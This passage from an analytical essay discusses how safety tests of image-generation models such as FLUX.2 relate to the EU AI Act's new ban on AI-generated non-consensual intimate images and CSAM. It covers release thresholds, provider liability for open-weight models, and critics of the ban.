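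### Relative and absolute thresholds

A developer that will release any model no worse than those already available can justify almost any release if the available models are bad enough. Suppose the worst one produces violating images on 50 percent of attempts. A new model with a rate of 40 percent would be acceptable, and so would ten such models from ten developers. Each developer could truthfully claim that its own release made little difference, but together the releases would give abusers a wide choice of tools. The standard would not improve over time, because nobody can withdraw a released model and developers could keep citing the worst one to justify later releases.

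An alternative is an absolute threshold, such as a violation rate below 0.5 percent for each harm, but absolute rates depend heavily on the prompts. In *InGuard*, the same FLUX.2 model would pass or fail a 5 percent limit depending on which prompt set the tester chose. Ratios between models' rates only partly avoid this problem. Harder prompts should raise every model's rate, but the FLUX.2 model's lead over a single rival also varied widely between prompt sets.

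A sensible release rule would therefore fix the kinds of prompts in advance, set an absolute limit on the vulnerabilities they expose, and require the model to do about as well as the best comparable rival. Black Forest Labs has not published such a limit or said what result would have led it to hold a model back. The tests changed the models, because the company trained against the findings, but it is less clear whether any result could have stopped a release.

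### What a comparison shows other developers

Supporters of published comparisons can reply that a low relative vulnerability rate shows what is achievable. Black Forest Labs calls itself a small team, and its models do well in votes on image quality. If it can make a model ten times less vulnerable without making it much worse, larger companies can't plausibly claim that doing so is too difficult or too damaging to quality. Customers and model-sharing sites can then ask those companies why their models do so badly in the comparisons.

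This is a good reason to publish comparisons, but a weaker reason to release a particular model. Black Forest Labs could have published the same results without releasing the weights, although outsiders could not then have checked them. Rivals would also learn more from a detailed account of the fine-tuning, which the company has described only in outline.

Until recently, a developer that ignored this pressure risked little more than embarrassment. EU law may strengthen that pressure, because its standard for safeguards depends partly on what the best developers are doing.

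### What the EU ban covers

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two prohibitions to Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Point (ba) concerns AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person engaged in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent to the generation or manipulation. Point (bb) concerns systems that generate or manipulate CSAM, as defined in an earlier EU directive, unless a defence applies under national law.

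Both points prohibit placing such a system on the EU market, putting it into service and using it. Read alone, they would cover nearly every capable image generator, so paragraph 1a narrows them. A provider, meaning the company that offers the system, breaks the ban only in one of these situations:

- Making the prohibited material is the system's intended purpose.
- Users can get such material without "significant technical modification", as a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system's design or abilities, and the provider has not put adequate safeguards in place to reliably prevent this and to correct misuse that comes to light.

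An app that advertises undressing people has a prohibited purpose. A general-purpose image tool does not, so its legality depends on whether prohibited output is foreseeable and reproducible, and on the tool's safeguards. A tool with some vulnerabilities can still be lawful if its safeguards are adequate. Organisations that use a system break the ban only if they use it to make prohibited material, so producing such an image by accident is not a breach.

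The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is the lower of the two, according to *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a briefing by the Irish law firm William Fry. A small company with a turnover of €20 million would face a fine of at most €1.4 million.

### When a general-purpose tool breaks the ban

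People already use general-purpose image models so widely to make NCII that few providers could credibly call it unforeseeable. A provider can't use a lack of testing as a defense, because the question is what it could reasonably have foreseen.

"Reproducible" is harder to define, and the regulation sets no numerical threshold. The term presumably excludes a single image that nobody can produce again. But a model that produces a violating image on 1 percent of attempts has a 95 percent chance of producing at least one in about 300 attempts, and someone with a fast model could make that many in an afternoon. A court could reasonably call this reproducible, even though any single attempt would probably not produce a violating image.

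The meaning of "significant technical modification" matters most for open-weight models. Rewording a prompt doesn't modify anything, while fine-tuning a model on a new collection of explicit pictures probably is significant. Leaving out a filter changes the software, but takes so little effort that it probably isn't significant. Under the regulation's recitals (explanatory passages that guide interpretation), safeguards should also take account of easy, foreseeable circumvention like this. On that reading, a provider can't rely on a filter that any downloader can omit.

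Adding a ready-made LoRA also takes little skill, but only because somebody else has already done the difficult part. It would be fairer to hold the LoRA's maker responsible than the original model's developer, at least if the developer had made the model reasonably hard to modify.

Under the recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of prohibited material in each specific case. The examples include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering, restricting use and detecting abuse. William Fry infers that a provider relying only on contract terms would struggle to show that its safeguards are adequate.

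The recitals, which accept a sufficient reduction, are in some tension with paragraph 1a, which requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material. A court would probably read the two together and tolerate a low failure rate, but how low is uncertain.

The European Commission has published draft guidelines on how the ban applies, which are open for comment until 8 January 2027 (The Brussels Times, 2026). They supplement its earlier guidance on prohibited AI practices (Sky TG24, *Deepfake sessuali e AI*, 2026). The wording may change after the consultation, and even the final version is unlikely to settle every dispute. The Commission describes its 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices as non-binding and leaves authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice.

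### What a third-party count could prove

William Fry advises providers to keep a documented assessment of whether prohibited output is foreseeable and reproducible, along with evidence that they have tested their safeguards. A third-party test could supply much of this, but some measurements would help more than others:

| Legal question | Useful evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Is the outcome reproducible? | Success rates over repeated attempts | A count with one attempt per prompt |
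| Does it require significant modification? | Rates without filters and after light modification | Rates with a filter that users can leave out |
| Do the safeguards match the state of the art? | Comparison with the best similar models | Comparison with the worst model |
| Do they reliably prevent the outcome? | Absolute rates for each harm and type of attack | A relative rate or a percentage reduction |
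| Does the provider correct misuse? | Records of reports and fixes, with new tests after each fix | Tests from before release |

A provider that publishes its model's rate relative to rivals can have that comparison used against it. Suppose its model produces violating images on 8 percent of attempts, the worst rival on 80 percent and the best rival on 2 percent. The provider can advertise a rate one-tenth of the worst rival's, but a regulator could use the same results to argue that its safeguards fall short of the state of the art, because its rate is four times the best rival's.

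FLUX.2 might come out well in such a comparison, since Black Forest Labs claims a large lead over models from much bigger companies. The results could then be used against its rivals as evidence that better safeguards were available. They would be less useful in FLUX.2's own defence, because without absolute rates they can't show that its safeguards are reliable. The 77 to 98 percent reduction from post-training has the same limitation, because it doesn't show how many vulnerabilities remain.

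The company's claim that standard moderation nearly eliminates the remaining vulnerabilities is also weak evidence, because the company gives no rates. For a hosted service, the provider could fix this by publishing test results for the whole service with its actual filters running. For a downloadable model, the provider would also need to publish results without the filters.

A count of potential NCII could include images that don't matter under the ban, because labellers may use a broader definition than the law does. Cinder's labellers considered whether an identifiable person was in a state of undress, which might include someone in underwear. Point (ba) doesn't cover a partly nude picture that shows no intimate parts or sexually explicit activity. It also excludes cartoonish pictures and changes to an existing intimate image that make it no more revealing or explicit, such as a new background.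 Testers could solve this by giving each image a second label based on the legal definition.

A provider without test results would find it hard to show that its safeguards "demonstrably" work, as the EU legal test requires. It would therefore be a mistake for companies to test less, though some may be tempted to because a test that finds violating images gives them written proof that their model can produce such images.

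The ban also affects testing. Under the recitals, red-teaming to assess compliance counts as a legitimate use for CSAM, but only where national law provides a defence, as the UK's planned testing defence would. Point (ba) has no equivalent exception for NCII, so a firm that deliberately generates nude images of a real person without consent may break the ban, even if its aim is to improve safety. Firms can avoid this by using adult volunteers, because point (ba) doesn't apply when the person has given explicit consent. But testers still have no clearly lawful way to check whether a model will produce nude images of celebrities who have not consented.

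### Developers who release only weights

The ban applies to AI systems, and a file of weights may not be one. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, shows that Article 2 lists AI systems and general-purpose AI models separately. On a natural reading, weights are a model, which becomes part of a system once someone adds the software needed to use it.

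The Act's usual exemption for open-source software does not cover practices banned under Article 5. Alexandersson (2026) notes this in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, a commentary for the Swedish site Femte juli, but considers it uncertain whether distributing weights alone is prohibited. However, someone who modifies a general-purpose model and offers a finished system for making prohibited material can fall under the ban.

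There are two reasons to think that developers of open-weight models can't ignore the ban. First, the recitals mention open-source releases when they discuss which corrective measures are reasonable, so the legislators evidently expected the ban to cover at least some of them. Second, developers tend to release more than the weights. FLUX.2 [dev] comes with filters and sample code, and a package that a user can run immediately looks more like a system than weights alone do. A developer that publishes only weights has a fairly good argument that the ban doesn't apply, but that argument gets weaker the more the developer adds to make the model usable.

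The allowance for open-source releases also covers only what a provider should do after it learns that people are getting around its safeguards. A developer can't recall downloaded copies, so it would be unreasonable to expect it to fix them. The recitals don't link the allowance to prevention, although preventive measures do have to be reasonable for the specific system. If anything, a developer that can't correct its mistakes after release has more reason to prevent them beforehand.

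Even if weights alone fall outside the ban, it will probably still affect their developers. A company that builds an image app on FLUX.2 provides an AI system and has to show that its safeguards are adequate. William Fry advises businesses to ask the suppliers of any third-party generative tools they use for confirmation of safeguards and testing. Commercial customers may therefore demand absolute rates that the developer has never published.

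The ban is least likely to cover people who run a model at home. Alexandersson states that it applies to private individuals, but William Fry points out that Article 2(10) of the Act excludes people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional activity. William Fry's reading is more convincing because it rests on a specific provision. National criminal law still applies to these users, but enforcing it usually depends on someone discovering the images.

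### The case for the ban and its critics

Supporters of the ban want to stop abuse before anyone makes the image. Sky TG24 quoted Henna Virkkunen, a vice-president of the European Commission, as saying that removing content only after the harm is done isn't nearly enough. In TechCentral.ie's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, Michael McNamara, who co-led the European Parliament's work on the law, also says the ban stops the abuse at source. He told Euronews (2026) that earlier rules, which dealt mainly with content and privacy, left a great deal of legal uncertainty.

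Sergey Lagodinsky, another member of the Parliament who helped design the ban, said in Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) that he wanted to ban the technology instead of reprimanding platforms. The law professor Philipp Hacker was more cautious, expecting the ban to make this content harder to create and to make at least large companies think more about protective measures.

The case for acting at source is particularly strong for open-weight models, because no platform can intervene when someone makes images on a home computer. National authorities can remove an unsafe product from the EU market, Euronews reported, but the ban can do little about copies people already have. Early enforcement has also focused elsewhere. On the day the ban began to apply, the Commission used a separate law, the Digital Services Act, to question Apple's App Store, Google Play, Google Search and Meta about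 nudification apps.

AlgorithmWatch, a human rights organisation based in Berlin and Zurich, supported a ban but worried about its effect on open-source developers. *Addition to the AI Act* (Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026) set out the organisation's position in April, before the EU agreed the final text. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann argued that nobody can guarantee that users won't get around a safeguard, so the law should punish only providers that fail to take adequate precautions. They also wanted providers to review and test their safeguards regularly. If a third party removes the safeguards while building its own application, they would hold that party liable, not the original model's developer.

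The final text largely meets the first of these demands, since a provider with adequate safeguards does not break the ban. It doesn't fully adopt AlgorithmWatch's position on removed safeguards, because a provider must still allow for foreseeable circumvention that needs no significant modification. The EU's approach is better on this point, because a developer shouldn't be able to avoid responsibility by attaching a filter that everyone knows users can delete in a minute. But AlgorithmWatch is right that if removing a safeguard takes real expertise, data and computing, the person who removes it should be liable. Testers could help authorities distinguish these cases by measuring how much effort removal takes.

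In the joint paper *The AI Omnibus* (2026), European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, joined AlgorithmWatch, Amnesty International and others in urging the Parliament to reject the whole regulation, mostly because it weakened other parts of the AI Act. The groups agreed that the harms are severe, but objected that legislators had rushed the ban through a supposedly technical bill when the Act already had a procedure for reviewing prohibited practices.

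They also criticised the drafting, arguing that the ban's concepts of intimacy and sexual content may be too broad and could affect consensual adult expression, sex workers, sexual health information and security testing. Like AlgorithmWatch in April, they opposed making a provider liable simply because someone can jailbreak or adapt a general-purpose system.

The regulation's text addresses some of these objections by excluding invented people and consensual images and allowing for medical uses. But a model can't tell whether the person in a photograph has consented, so developers may find it easiest to comply by suppressing nudity altogether. EDRi's prediction of excessive filtering is therefore plausible, even though the law doesn't require such filtering. Publishing each model's failures on lawful prompts, such as requests for nude paintings of invented adults, would show whether this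 is happening.
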